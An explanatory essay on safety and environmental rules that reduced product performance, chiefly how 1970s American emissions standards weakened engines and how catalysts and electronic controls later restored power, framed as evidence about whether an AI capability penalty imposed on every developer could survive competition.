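# Safety and environmental rules that reduced product performance, and what they suggest for AI

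## What it means for a rule to cost performance

Governments regulate cars, trucks and aircraft to reduce deaths, injuries and pollution. Most of these rules require makers to add something to the product. A carmaker that must fit seat belts, for example, installs them and charges a little more, and the car drives as it did before. Compliance equipment is the parts and procedures that a maker adds to meet a rule, and people pay for it in money.

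Other rules leave the user with a worse product. Heavy trucks in the European Union carry a speed limiter, a device that stops the driver from exceeding a set speed, such as 90 km/h. The truck may cost much the same to buy, but it covers fewer kilometres in a day. A performance loss is a reduction in what a product does for its user, whether in power, speed or range of tasks.

Owners and buyers have more reason to get around a rule that reduces performance than one that only adds equipment. Removing a seat belt gains an owner little, but disabling a truck's speed limiter makes the truck faster, and a buyer who dislikes a weak engine can look for a rival car with a stronger one. So whether a performance loss lasts depends at least as much on users and competitors as on the regulator.

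### Equipment and performance

Regulators have a good method for pricing equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes American vehicle safety standards, pays contractors to take cars apart. They weigh each component, estimate the cost of its material, labour and tooling, and multiply the total by 1.51 to cover the maker's fixed costs and the dealer's margin. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards) (Simons, 2024), which relies mainly on these teardowns, estimates that the seat belts in an average 2019 passenger car cost $205.54 in 2019 dollars and weighed about 20 pounds. All the safety technology linked to the standards came to $2,428 and 239 pounds, or 9.2 percent of the car's price and 7.2 percent of its weight.

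Simons attributes only $79.62 of the seat-belt figure to the standard itself. He attributes the rest to belts that makers would have fitted anyway, assuming that the share of cars with a feature would have stayed at its level just before the rule was under consideration. This is debatable, since makers might have gone on to fit the feature more widely. But the assumption is explicit, so readers who disagree can change it and redo the calculation.

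Safety equipment can also reduce a car's performance slightly, because it adds weight. A heavier car burns more fuel, and NHTSA includes the cost of that fuel in its report on the costs and benefits of the standards from 1968 to 2019. A heavier car with the same engine also accelerates a little more slowly. The distinction between equipment and performance therefore depends on whether a rule mainly raises the price or mainly reduces performance, and nearly all the effect of seat belts is on the price.

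The manufacturer often decides whether a rule raises a product's price or reduces its performance. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2011), making a car burn less fuel can require more expensive materials, more complicated manufacturing, or a tradeoff with other attributes such as power or size. The same fuel-economy rule can therefore lead one firm to make a more expensive car and another to make a slower one.

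Lin and Linn (2019), in *Environmental Regulation and Product Attributes*, set out the economics of that choice with the example of a refrigerator. Thicker insulation saves energy but may take up storage space. Call energy efficiency $m$ and storage space $x$, and let $W_m$ and $W_x$ be what buyers would pay for a little more of each. Without a rule, the most profitable design satisfies

$$\frac{W_m}{W_x} = -\frac{dx}{dm}$$

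Without an efficiency standard, the maker adds insulation until buyers value the next bit of lost space exactly as much as the energy it would save. A standard puts an implicit price on inefficiency, so the maker moves further along the same curve, giving up more space for efficiency. Buyers now value the last bit of lost space more than the efficiency they got for it, and that gap is the rule's performance cost to them at the margin.

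A rule on one attribute can also make others worse. A firm with a fixed research budget that spends more of it on emissions has less to spend on the cabin or on reliability. Lin and Linn found that Europe's carbon dioxide standards for new cars had only small effects on horsepower and weight but reduced "residual quality", their term for everything else that buyers pay for. The combined changes in attributes undid at least 25 percent of the gains from lower fuel costs and emissions. Residual quality is whatever remains after a statistical model has accounted for the measured attributes, so the 25 percent figure depends on the model. In their theory, a rule on one attribute can also improve another.

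### Incidental and intended loss

Some performance loss is a side effect of meeting a rule, and better engineering may reverse this incidental loss. The usual example is the American emissions standards of the 1970s, which limited tailpipe emissions, not engine power. Engines lost power because of the methods carmakers first used to comply. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016), a think tank, describes the Clean Air Act of 1970 as "technology-forcing" legislation because Congress set emissions standards that no existing technology could meet and left firms free to develop or license any technology that would meet them. A firm that built a clean and powerful engine would have complied in full.

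Intended loss is performance that a regulator removes because the performance itself is the hazard. Speed limits and speed limiters, for example, are meant to reduce speed. Restoring a limited truck's lost speed would also bring back longer braking distances and harder collisions. A better engine cannot prevent this, although better brakes might weaken the case for the limit.

The practical test is to imagine the performance restored and ask whether the harm returns. A few rules do not fit this test neatly. Some American diesel trucks automatically cut their power or speed, which is called a derate, when the emissions system fails or its fluid tank runs dry. The cut is deliberate, but the truck's power is not the hazard, and the derate exists to make the owner repair the system or fill the tank.

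Evidence from cars suggests that incidental loss can fade. Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, found that the burden on buyers was heavy under the first standards of the 1970s and much lighter under later ones, because compliance technology improved. Huang, Helfand and colleagues, in *Re-searching for hidden costs*, coded professional reviews of cars from model years 2014 and 2015 and found little correlation between fuel-saving technologies and reviewers' complaints about driving. Bad reviews seemed to depend more on how well a carmaker had implemented a technology than on the technology itself. That is encouraging, but it rests on reviewers' opinions of two model years, and by then carmakers had decades of practice at meeting environmental rules.

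### Why lost performance is hard to price

A nonpecuniary cost is one that people bear as a worse product or lost time. Bresnahan and Yao applied the term to driveability, the car industry's word for how smoothly and promptly a car starts, idles and accelerates. Nobody had yet estimated the cost of worse driveability, although many people had reason to think it was a major part of the cost of the emissions standards. For the first standards of the 1970s, Bresnahan and Yao estimated that it was larger than either the cost of the pollution-control equipment or the cost of the extra fuel.

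This kind of performance loss is easy to miss. An engine's hesitation doesn't appear on any invoice, and a contractor who takes the car apart will find every pollution-control part but no sign of the hesitation. Even engineers have no single measure of it. *Toward better drivability*, a study of electric cars, lists the separate manoeuvres in which developers judge a car, including pulling away, shifting gear and "tip-in", a small press on the accelerator while cruising. According to the study, getting tip-in right takes expertise built on experience.

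Users also differ in how much they mind losing performance. Someone who tows a trailer through mountains will feel the loss of thirty horsepower every week, while someone who only drives to the shops may never notice it. A single dollar figure for the loss averages over people who would value it very differently.

So economists infer the value of performance from what people choose. In a typical study they take data on which cars people bought, or said they would buy, and estimate how strongly an attribute such as acceleration attracts buyers and how strongly price puts them off. Dividing one by the other gives a sum of money. In the notation of Greene, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Consumer Willingness to Pay for Vehicle Attributes*, where $U$ is the buyer's satisfaction, $x$ the attribute and $p$ the price,

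$$\text{marginal willingness to pay} = -\frac{\partial U/\partial x}{\partial U/\partial p}$$

Estimates of how much buyers value a car's attributes vary widely. Greene and colleagues collected 52 papers on American car buyers and calculated 777 such values. They cite an earlier review in which the value of an extra hundredth of a horsepower per pound of car ran from $160 to $5,500. By their conversion, that gain takes a little under two seconds off the time to reach 60 mph. Differences in data, method, region and date accounted for only about a third of the variation across all the attributes they studied. Even with a single set of sales data, one pair of economists produced estimates that imply the same gain is worth $303 or $8, depending on which variables they put in the model and in what form. Researchers calculate these values by dividing by the estimated effect of price, so a modest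 error in that estimate distorts all of them. The models also seldom include safety, reliability or comfort, which buyers care about, because the data are lacking.

Some performance losses can be estimated, at least roughly. Greene and colleagues pooled the estimates for acceleration and found them more consistent with one another than the estimates for fuel costs, though the average remained uncertain. For a speed limit, distance and speed give the hours lost, but someone still has to price each hour, which is worth different amounts to a haulage firm and to a family on holiday.

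The uncertainty has political consequences, because a cost that analysts must infer can be very large in one analysis and absent from another. NHTSA's *PRIA Appendix 2* (2025), which supports a proposal to loosen American fuel-economy standards, values a mix of vehicles closer to what buyers want at $17 billion to $18 billion a year, most of the benefit the appendix claims for the proposal. The estimate starts from the prices that carmakers had paid one another for compliance credits. Those prices rose markedly as earlier standards tightened, which the analysts took as a sign that buyers were reluctant to give up less efficient cars.

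The $17 billion estimate combines the features that buyers forgo with money costs such as technology and maintenance, so it is not a pure measure of lost performance. It also assumes that buyers who pass over an efficient car are worse off on balance when a rule leads them to buy it. The agency's main analysis of the same proposal does not impose that assumption. If some buyers underestimate their fuel savings, part of the $17 billion is no loss to them. The appendix was written to support a looser rule, so the figure is one side's estimate. The opposite error, counting only the equipment and treating the lost performance as zero, would have missed the largest cost that Bresnahan and Yao found.

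### Coverage, substitutes and tampering

When a rule reduces performance and users mind, whether the reduction lasts depends partly on coverage, the share of competing products and firms that the rule binds. A carmaker that alone gives up a fifth of its engine power will lose customers to its rivals and will probably reverse the decision. If every carmaker must give it up, the loss of power is just as large, but no rival gains an advantage, and buyers who want the old power can't find it in a new car.

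Few rules cover every product a buyer might choose. An uncovered substitute is a product that does a similar job but falls outside the rule. For example, a driver who dislikes this year's engines can keep an old car for another three years, which may leave the air dirtier than a milder rule would have. A rule can also create substitutes by treating similar products differently. American fuel-economy standards are less strict for light trucks than for passenger cars, which gives makers a reason to sell more light trucks. More buyers will switch when the substitute is closer and the performance loss is larger.

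Tampering is the removal or disabling of a required device to regain lost performance. It requires a device that someone can get at and a gain worth the trouble and the risk of a fine. Once engineers have eliminated an incidental loss, the owner has no reason to tamper, but an intended loss provides a motive for as long as the rule is in force, so enforcement has to last as long too.

Makers can also evade a rule by satisfying the test rather than its purpose. Lin and Linn cite research showing that European carmakers designed cars to do well in the official laboratory test, so fuel use fell only about half as much on the road as it did in the test. They distinguish this from outright cheating, and the gap came from a weakness in the measurement rather than tampering by owners. The result for the regulator is similar, because the rule achieves less than compliance on paper would imply.

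### The question for AI, and the choice of cases

A capability penalty is what an AI system can no longer do, or does less well, because of a safety measure. Writers on AI safety often call it the alignment tax or the safety tax.

A developer that accepts such a penalty alone is like the carmaker that gives up power when its rivals do not, because its customers can go to a rival whose system does more. The older cases may help to show whether a safety measure that makes an AI system less capable can survive competition if a rule imposes it on every developer.

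The evidence comes from six cases: the American emissions standards of the 1970s, the 55 mph national speed limit, speed limiters on European trucks, derates on American diesel trucks, the ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States, and the limit on engine power that Japanese carmakers accepted. They qualify because a law imposed the loss of performance, or an industry adopted it under threat of law, and because the response left evidence we can examine.

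This selection favours road vehicles, which account for five of the six cases. Changes in their performance are well documented because governments register cars and trucks, police record crashes, and makers publish horsepower. The selection also favours rules that took effect. Where legislators dropped a proposal because the performance loss looked too large, there is no response to study, so the six cases probably make imposing such a loss look easier than it usually is.

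## How 1970s emissions standards cut engine power

American cars of the early 1970s had less power and ran less smoothly than those of the late 1960s, partly because of emissions standards. Insurance charges, heavier bodies and, later, fuel prices also affected performance. In 1971 and 1972, carmakers changed how they stated horsepower, which made the loss of power look much larger than it was.

### What Congress demanded

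Emissions standards limited three pollutants from petrol engines. Unburned hydrocarbons are fuel that escapes the flame. Carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns with too little air. Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of the flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. Federal limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide began with 1968 models. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress set much stricter limits to protect health, regardless of cost, and required each car to meet them for five years or 50,000 miles. Manufacturers faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits.

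*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a report for California's air regulator, lists the federal limits in grams per mile. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and later Congress postponed the strictest limits, so the last row of the table shows what the law first required, and the rows above it show what carmakers had to meet.

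| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1968–1971 | 4.1 | 34 | no limit |
| 1972 | 3.0 | 28 | no limit |
| 1973–1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975–1976 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975–1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Carmakers met the 1972 to 1974 limits mostly by changing how the engine burned its fuel, which reduced power and driveability. This happened even though the limits look mild next to the original ones. They applied to every new car, regardless of manufacturer. Pollution per mile from new American cars has fallen by more than 99 percent since 1967, and Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues attribute most of that fall to exhaust standards.

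### Why cleaner engines were weaker

Engineers can stop pollutants from forming in the cylinder or clean the exhaust afterwards. Virtually no American models had catalytic converters until the 1975 model year, according to *Environmental Change and Hedonic Cost Functions for Automobiles* (Berry, Kortum and Pakes, 1996). So engineers had to meet the early standards mainly by changing combustion. In the 1960s they often made combustion hotter to burn up hydrocarbons, according to *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016). But nitrogen oxides form only above about 1,600°C. Once regulators limited nitrogen oxides as well, engineers had to cool the flame without losing the hydrocarbon reductions they had already made.

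**Lower compression.** The compression ratio is the volume of the cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke divided by the volume when it is at the top. Squeezing the mixture harder before it burns gets more work out of the same fuel. In an idealised engine the share of the fuel's heat that becomes work is

$$\eta = 1 - r^{\,1-\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the compression ratio and $\gamma$ is a property of the gas, about 1.3 for a mixture of fuel and air. With a ratio of 10 the engine turns 50 percent of the heat into work, and with a ratio of 8.5 it turns 47 percent. The engine therefore loses about 5 percent of its output from the same fuel. Real engines fall well short of these figures, but they lose a roughly similar proportion.

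Carmakers lowered compression to prepare for catalytic converters, which needed unleaded petrol. Refiners had added lead to prevent knock, which happens when the last part of the fuel-air mixture explodes instead of burning smoothly. High compression makes knock more likely, and a fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. Octane and compression had risen together since the 1920s, as the Department of Energy's *Engine Compression Ratio and Gasoline Octane Rating Diverge* (2018) illustrates. But lead also coats the metals in a catalytic converter and stops them working, so carmakers needed engines that could run on unleaded fuel of lower octane. Lower-compression engines and low-lead petrol reached the market together in 1971. In response, *1971 Cars and the "New" Gasolines* (Morris, Rogers and Poskitt, 1971) tested fuel economy and acceleration in eight matched pairs of 1970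 and 1971 cars.

Refiners could have raised octane without lead. Cantwell, Kinnear and Russell (1975), in *The Effect of Emission Standards and Gasoline Quality on Fuel Consumption*, calculated that unleaded petrol of 96 octane would use 2 percent less crude oil than the 91-octane fuel then on sale, because engines could use it more efficiently. They put the cost to refiners at up to $20 billion. Drivers therefore lost power to lower compression partly because refiners did not make that investment, which motorists would probably have paid for through higher petrol prices.

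To cut emissions, carmakers began firing the spark later, which engineers call retarding the timing. An engine makes the most power when the spark fires slightly before the piston reaches the top, because the mixture takes time to burn and pressure then peaks just as the piston starts down. With a later spark, more of the fuel burned while the piston was already moving away, so the gas pushed it less hard and left the cylinder hotter. Hydrocarbons kept burning in the hotter exhaust, and the lower peak temperature during combustion produced less nitrogen oxide. The later spark reduced power and fuel economy.

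**Leaner mixtures.** Burning a pound of petrol completely takes about 14.7 pounds of air. Engines make the most power on a richer mixture, and the surplus fuel leaves as hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Makers cut both by giving the engine less fuel for the same air, which reduced its power. Carburettors, which mixed fuel and air before electronic injection replaced them, also could not distribute a lean mixture evenly among the cylinders. Some cylinders got too little fuel to burn reliably, especially when the engine was cold, so the car hesitated, surged or stalled. Slightly lean mixtures also produce more nitrogen oxide because they have spare oxygen and still burn hot, while only very lean mixtures burn cool.

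**Exhaust gas recirculation** fed some of the exhaust back into the cylinder to reduce nitrogen oxides. Exhaust has already burned, so it absorbs heat without adding energy, which cools the flame. It also displaces fresh fuel and air and slows the burning, so too much of it makes the engine run roughly. Too little heat in the cylinder would also have left more hydrocarbons unburned. Engineers therefore used a temperature sensor to switch the system on only when the engine was warm, and Johnson writes that these sensors were less reliable than makers and owners wanted.

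A belt from the engine drives an air pump that blows fresh air into the exhaust ports, where hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide are still hot enough to burn. Turning the pump takes a little power, but the pump harms driveability much less than a lean mixture or a late spark because it acts after combustion.

**Early catalytic converters.** The converters that most carmakers fitted for 1975 turned hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. They added some resistance to the exhaust, which slightly reduced power, and they raised the price of the car. But engineers no longer had to suppress those two pollutants as much inside the cylinder, so they could set the timing and mixture closer to what suited the engine.

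The fuel figures fit this account. Cantwell and colleagues tested six cars from 1970 and 22 each from 1974 and 1975, and combined the results with earlier data. Fuel economy fell by an average of 14 percent between 1967 and 1974, then recovered about half of that loss in 1975, even though the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide roughly halved that year. The catalyst allowed cars to meet the stricter limits with less loss of performance.

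### How much of the drop was on paper

American carmakers had long advertised gross horsepower, which they measured by running a bare engine on a test stand with ideal ignition timing, an open exhaust, and no alternator or water pump to drive. Net horsepower is measured on the same kind of stand, but with the engine's normal accessories, timing and exhaust. Net figures had existed for decades but rarely appeared in advertisements, according to *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings*, an article on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor. Then California passed a law that required makers to state only net power in sales material for cars from 1972 on. Many makers published both figures for 1971 and only net figures after that.

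The Cadillac Eldorado, with its 500-cubic-inch engine, is a useful example because Cadillac published both ratings during the change.

| | 1970 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross horsepower | 400 | 365 |
| Net horsepower | not published | 235 |

The engine's rating fell 41 percent, from 400 horsepower in 1970 to 235 in 1971, but 130 of that 165-horsepower drop is the difference between the gross and net ratings of the same 1971 engine. The gross rating fell by 35 horsepower, about 9 percent, after a cut in compression to prepare for unleaded fuel.

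Even so, 9 percent probably understates what the driver lost. A gross test uses ideal timing and leaves off the accessories, so it misses any power lost to a later spark or an air pump in the car. Ate Up With Motor guesses that the 1970 engine would have made 275 to 285 net horsepower. If so, the installed engine lost 40 to 50 horsepower, or 15 to 18 percent. Between a fifth and a third of the apparent drop was therefore real, and the rest came from the switch to net ratings.

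No general formula can convert old gross ratings into net ones, because the gap was sometimes as little as 5 percent and sometimes more than 25. For the Cadillac it was 36 percent. The gross figures were also unreliable. Makers inflated them in the 1950s to sell cars, but by the late 1960s they often understated the power of their strongest engines, partly to avoid trouble with insurers and safety campaigners, and partly to get cars into easier drag-racing classes, which sometimes depended on advertised horsepower and weight. General Motors limited every passenger car except the Corvette to one advertised horsepower per ten pounds of weight, so Pontiac rated nearly the same engine at 325 horsepower in the light Firebird and 360 in the heavier GTO. Any single comparison between 1970 and 1971 ratings could be off by several percent, even if both are gross figures.

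The change in ratings also suited carmakers, because it let them tell legislators that the horsepower race was over and made it hard for customers to see how much power engines had actually lost to lower compression and emissions equipment.

### How much power cars lost, and to what

Published ratings after 1972 are comparable with one another, and they kept falling. The strongest version of Pontiac's 455-cubic-inch engine made 310 net horsepower in 1973 and 200 in 1976, 35 percent less. But this drop is a poor measure of what the standards did to any one engine, because the top rating can fall simply because a maker stops selling its most highly tuned version.

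The data of Berry and colleagues cover about half of American car production from 1972 to 1982. In that sample, average horsepower fell by roughly a third, from about 148 to near 100. But average weight also fell, from about 3,800 pounds to 2,800, so horsepower per pound, which largely determines acceleration, fell by only about 8 percent. By the conversion that Greene and colleagues used in their review of car buyers, that adds only roughly half a second to the time a car takes to reach 60 mph. Over the same years, average fuel economy rose from 14 miles per gallon to about 23.

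Performance was probably worse in the middle of the decade than at either end, because cars got heavier before they got lighter. In the new-car sample in *New and Used Automobiles* (Gordon 1990), the average car weighed 3,591 pounds in 1972 and 3,847 in 1974. General Motors then cut 738 pounds from a full-size Pontiac for 1977, while the rating of its Chevrolet twin stayed at 145 horsepower. A car like that accelerated faster with no more power, so a chart of horsepower alone would not show the improvement.

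Emissions standards were only one cause of these changes. Before 1970, some insurers were imposing prohibitive surcharges on very powerful cars or refusing to cover them, which would have reduced demand for the strongest engines even without the standards. Fuel prices jumped in late 1973 and again in 1979, giving buyers reason to want smaller engines. Federal fuel-economy standards, which began with 1978 models, pushed makers in the same direction. Recessions and high interest rates also affected which cars people could afford.

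These causes are easier to separate by date than by statistics. Carmakers lowered compression in 1971, and the limits of 1972 and 1973 took effect before the first jump in fuel prices. Fuel prices therefore explain little of the power lost in those years, and fuel-economy standards explain none of it, though insurance may have contributed. The evidence that emissions rules reduced power is weaker for later years. Chen and colleagues studied the standards of 1975 and of 1979 to 1981 and concluded that carmakers met both mainly with new technology rather than by cutting size or performance. The regulator they wrote for was preparing a greenhouse-gas rule and had an interest in that conclusion, but the fuel economy that cars regained in 1975 also supports it. Most of the fall in average horsepower after 1975 probably reflects smaller, lighter cars.

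### What lost driveability was worth

Horsepower figures don't measure everything drivers lost, since an engine can make its rated power and still stall at a junction. In 1973, Chrysler warned in a full-page newspaper advertisement that cars built to the 1976 limits would not run as well and could cost as much as $1,300 extra to own and drive over five years. Chrysler was campaigning against the limits, so its advertisement is weak evidence of what drivers later experienced.

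Bresnahan and Yao looked for the answer in the car market. They developed an econometric method for valuing lost driveability and applied it to the standards of 1972 to 1981. A price equation of the kind that economists commonly use for cars, simpler than a full model of the market, is enough to explain the idea and its main difficulty:

$$\ln P_{jt} = \alpha_t + \beta x_{jt} + \lambda s_{jt} + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

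Here $P_{jt}$ is the price of car $j$ in year $t$, $x_{jt}$ is its measurable features, such as weight and length, and $\alpha_t$ is the general level of car prices that year. The term $s_{jt}$ is the strictness of the emissions standard the car had to meet, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ covers everything else. If buyers pay less for a car that matches another in all these features but meets a stricter standard, $\lambda$ is negative, and its size is how much they valued what the standard took away.

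But all new cars in a given year had to meet the same federal standard, so $s_{jt}$ has the same value for every car in that year. The equation therefore cannot separate a loss of quality from a general change in prices. Gordon makes the same objection to using price equations for new cars in this period to measure quality changes that affect every model at once.

One way round the problem is to compare cars from the same year that had different equipment, which can show what buyers thought of each. Berry and colleagues describe data that Bresnahan and Yao collected from the EPA's list of test cars, showing whether each car had no special technology, one of three kinds of catalytic converter, or fuel injection. But before 1975 nearly every car had no special technology, so this comparison is of little use for studying the first standards, and the evidence for those years probably has to come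 from comparing model years.

The used-car market allows that kind of comparison. A buyer in 1975 could choose between a 1971 and a 1973 example of the same model, one built before the first standards of the 1970s and one after. The 1973 car would normally cost more because it was newer, so an economist must first assume how quickly cars lose value with age. If the premium for the 1973 car is smaller than its age would justify, the shortfall is a sign of lost driveability. Any error in the assumed depreciation therefore directly distorts the estimate.

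Bresnahan and Yao rank lost driveability as a larger cost of the first standards than either equipment or extra fuel, and other figures allow a rough estimate of that cost in dollars. In official price data that Gordon reports, emissions equipment added only about 1.3 percent to the price of a car between 1971 and 1974, or about $50 on the average 1974 car in his sample. The extra fuel cost more. A car driven 10,000 miles a year that gets 14 miles per gallon after losing 14 percent of its fuel economy burns about 100 more gallons a year, which cost $40 at 40 cents a gallon. If the standards of 1972 to 1974 caused only half of that loss, the extra fuel still comes to about $200 over ten years, before discounting for the delay. On these assumptions, lost driveability was worth at least a couple of hundred dollars on a car that cost about $3,800.

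Chen and colleagues seem to contradict this when they call equipment the predominant cost of emissions standards, but the two findings cover different years. In the same official data, equipment cost rose by about 4 percent of a car's price in 1975, when catalysts arrived, and by nearly 10 percent in 1981. Bresnahan and Yao found that by then better compliance technology was improving the cars themselves, so counting only the equipment would overstate the cost of the later standards.

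An estimate of lost driveability drawn from car prices could include the effects of other changes in the same years, such as price controls on new cars. In Gordon's data, the price of used cars rose by about 21 percent relative to new ones between 1970 and 1972, after he allowed for measured differences. A drop in the driveability of new cars would push prices the same way, because buyers would bid more for older cars that ran well. Gordon suggests instead that controls caused a shortage of new cars, and he points out that part of the rise reversed in 1973 and 1974.

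Safety rules also made cars heavier and more expensive. In the official data, safety equipment added about 7 percent to car prices between 1972 and 1974, far more than emissions equipment did. It accounted for some of the 256 pounds that the average car gained over those two years. Extra weight slows a car and increases its fuel use, so an analyst who ignored it would blame emissions standards for some of the effects of safety standards.

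The jump in fuel prices also changed what buyers would pay for different cars. *Automobile Prices and Quality* used American used-car prices from 1970 to 1981 to test whether buyers' relative valuations of car features stayed constant. Without an allowance for fuel costs, the results would have implied that tastes shifted significantly in the winter of 1973 to 1974 and again in 1979. An estimate of lost driveability needs the same allowance, or it will count a less efficient engine's extra fuel twice, once as fuel and once as poor quality.

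New-car prices are also hard to interpret, because makers do not simply charge what a car is worth to buyers. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found that makers at first absorbed the whole cost of new emissions equipment and passed on two-thirds of it a year later. If a maker holds its price steady while quality falls, the price does not reflect the loss. This is a reason to prefer evidence from used cars, where many separate sellers set the price.

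These problems affect the size of the estimate more than its direction. Retarded timing and lean mixtures make an engine hesitate regardless of prices, and the measured loss of fuel economy shows that manufacturers had moved their engines far from their best settings.

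## How carmakers and buyers responded, and how engine power came back

American carmakers argued against the emissions limits in the 1970s while developing the equipment to meet them. Congress and the EPA postponed the strictest limits several times, and by the time those limits took effect, engineers could clean the exhaust without weakening the engine much. Average horsepower took longer to recover because fuel prices and fuel-economy standards had also pushed buyers and carmakers towards smaller engines.

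### The campaign against the limits

In January 1969 Charles Heinen, the director of emission control at Chrysler, gave a paper titled "We've done the job—What's next?" to the Society of Automotive Engineers. The historian Ann Johnson writes that he questioned whether exhaust harmed health at all, arguing that people in Los Angeles lived at least as long as other Americans. He also put the national cost of further controls at $10 billion and expected them to worsen fuel economy. Fuel economy did get worse until 1974, and then catalytic converters reversed much of the loss.

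General Motors made a similar argument about health when its vice president for environmental affairs, Ernest Starkman, told a Senate hearing in 1972 that even the most polluted American cities did not need limits as strict as those planned for 1975. But Chen and colleagues conclude that carmakers mostly objected that the limits would cost too much, worsen driveability and leave buyers with less choice, and seldom argued that the limits were impossible to meet.

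In a 1973 newspaper advertisement, Chrysler claimed that no car company it knew of had found a way to meet both the 1975 and the 1976 emissions limits. It wanted Congress to adopt California's looser limits, which it thought it could meet without catalysts after one more year of work. The oil company Mobil made much the same case in an advertisement headed "The $66 billion mistake". Critics suspected Chrysler of stalling because it was spending only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford.

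The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to grant a one-year delay if makers had tried in good faith and still could not comply. The agency refused to grant one in 1972, and several makers sued. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the EPA had not adequately shown that the technology would be ready. The agency then granted the delay and set milder interim limits for 1975. In 1976, however, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a power company that states could set emission limits that no existing technology could meet.

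Congress postponed the limits again in 1974 and 1977. The table uses the federal limits that Chen and colleagues list, in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Original limit | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

Even then, the EPA granted waivers that let about a third of petrol cars from 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide, and small American makers could get a similar waiver for nitrogen oxides.

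The carmakers had a fair point about time. Ford reported needing 44 to 60 months for a significant design change, and Congress passed the 1970 law about 44 months before the 1975 models went on sale. A firm committing to a design that early would probably have chosen whatever it could build, even if the car drove badly. The delays gave engineers time to find something better. But the interim limits for 1975 were still strict enough that about 85 percent of new cars got catalytic converters, and Chrysler had been asking for limits it expected to meet without converters. If Congress had agreed, American cars might have kept their retarded ignition timing and lean mixtures for several more years.

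### Honda's answer

In late 1972, while the makers' lawsuit was still in court, the EPA tested prototypes of a Honda engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalyst. Honda called the design CVCC, for compound vortex controlled combustion. The spark plug lit a small pocket of rich mixture in a side chamber, and the flame spread into the main cylinder, where it ignited a mixture too lean for a spark to light reliably. The extra air kept carbon monoxide low, and the lean mixture burned cool enough to limit nitrogen oxides. Leftover hydrocarbons burned in a thermal reactor, a hot chamber in the exhaust.

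Honda had avoided catalysts because it doubted how long they would last, worried about what their chemical reactions might produce, and was unsure of the platinum supply. Its success made it much harder for larger companies to argue that the 1975 limits could not be met. It did not refute Chrysler's advertisement, because that covered the 1975 and 1976 limits together, and the 1976 limit on nitrogen oxides was far harder to meet.

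Honda's cars were also small. The engineer John Johnson (1988) suggests in *Automotive Emissions*, a review of the technology, that lean-burning engines might suit only cars under about 2,500 to 3,000 pounds, because nitrogen oxide emissions generally rise with weight. The average American car of 1974 weighed over 3,800 pounds. Toyota and Nissan accordingly used three-way catalysts on their larger engines and cheaper methods on smaller ones. Catalytic converters also appealed to Detroit's carmakers because they bolted onto the exhaust and left the basic engine unchanged.

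Chrysler still tried to do without catalysts. According to Chen and colleagues, it relied on an electronic system that controlled a lean air-fuel mixture in 1975 and 1976, then fitted catalysts in 1977 when that system could not meet stricter emissions limits.

### How catalysts and electronics ended the detuning

Engineers cannot get high power, good fuel economy and low emissions together by adjusting only the mixture of air and fuel. According to John Johnson, a typical petrol engine produces the most power at about 13.5 pounds of air per pound of fuel and has the best fuel economy at about 17. Emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide are lowest at around 16, but emissions of nitrogen oxides are then close to their highest. Above 17.5 the engine starts to misfire, so hydrocarbon emissions rise again.

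The catalytic converters introduced in 1975 removed part of this conflict by cleaning up hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust. They could not remove nitrogen oxides, so until 1980 engineers still limited those with a late spark and recirculated exhaust. The 1981 limit of 1 gram per mile was too strict for these methods.

The three-way catalyst solved this by treating all three pollutants at once, although hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide need oxygen to burn, while nitrogen oxides must lose it. At 14.7 pounds of air per pound of fuel, the exhaust contains about the right amount of oxygen for both reactions. The catalyst works well only when the ratio stays within about 0.05 of 14.7, or a third of one percent, and an ordinary carburettor could not stay that close as the driver sped up and slowed down.

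Engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust pipe, ahead of the catalyst. An electronic controller adds fuel when the sensor detects too much oxygen and cuts fuel when it detects too little. This continuous correction is called closed-loop control. Many cars had it in 1981, and fuel injection spread quickly after 1983. Because the catalyst removed most of the pollution, engineers could again time the spark for efficiency, and the controller could briefly enrich the mixture for full power during hard acceleration.

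Some compromise remained because a catalyst does little until it reaches 250 to 300°C. Warming up takes 20 to 120 seconds, and in that time a car can emit a quarter to three-quarters of the hydrocarbons allowed for the whole test.

Bresnahan and Yao's finding that the burden on buyers shrank over time fits this history. The early costs were high partly because makers had little time and had to spread the cost of tools for stopgap designs over a few years of production. Later, electronic controls and fuel injection cleaned the exhaust and also improved the cars, which offset part of the extra spending on equipment. Bresnahan and Yao put buyers' net saving from the 1975 converters, after fuel and maintenance, at $310 in 2002 dollars, while Chen and colleagues cite another estimate of only $65. Anyone who assumed in 1974 that each tighter limit would make cars drive worse would have badly overestimated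 the loss from later limits.

The makers' forecasts of equipment cost were also unreliable. The EPA found that its own forecasts came within 20 percent of the actual cost, while the makers' ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. The agency was judging its own forecasts, but makers had a reason to overstate the cost of rules they opposed.

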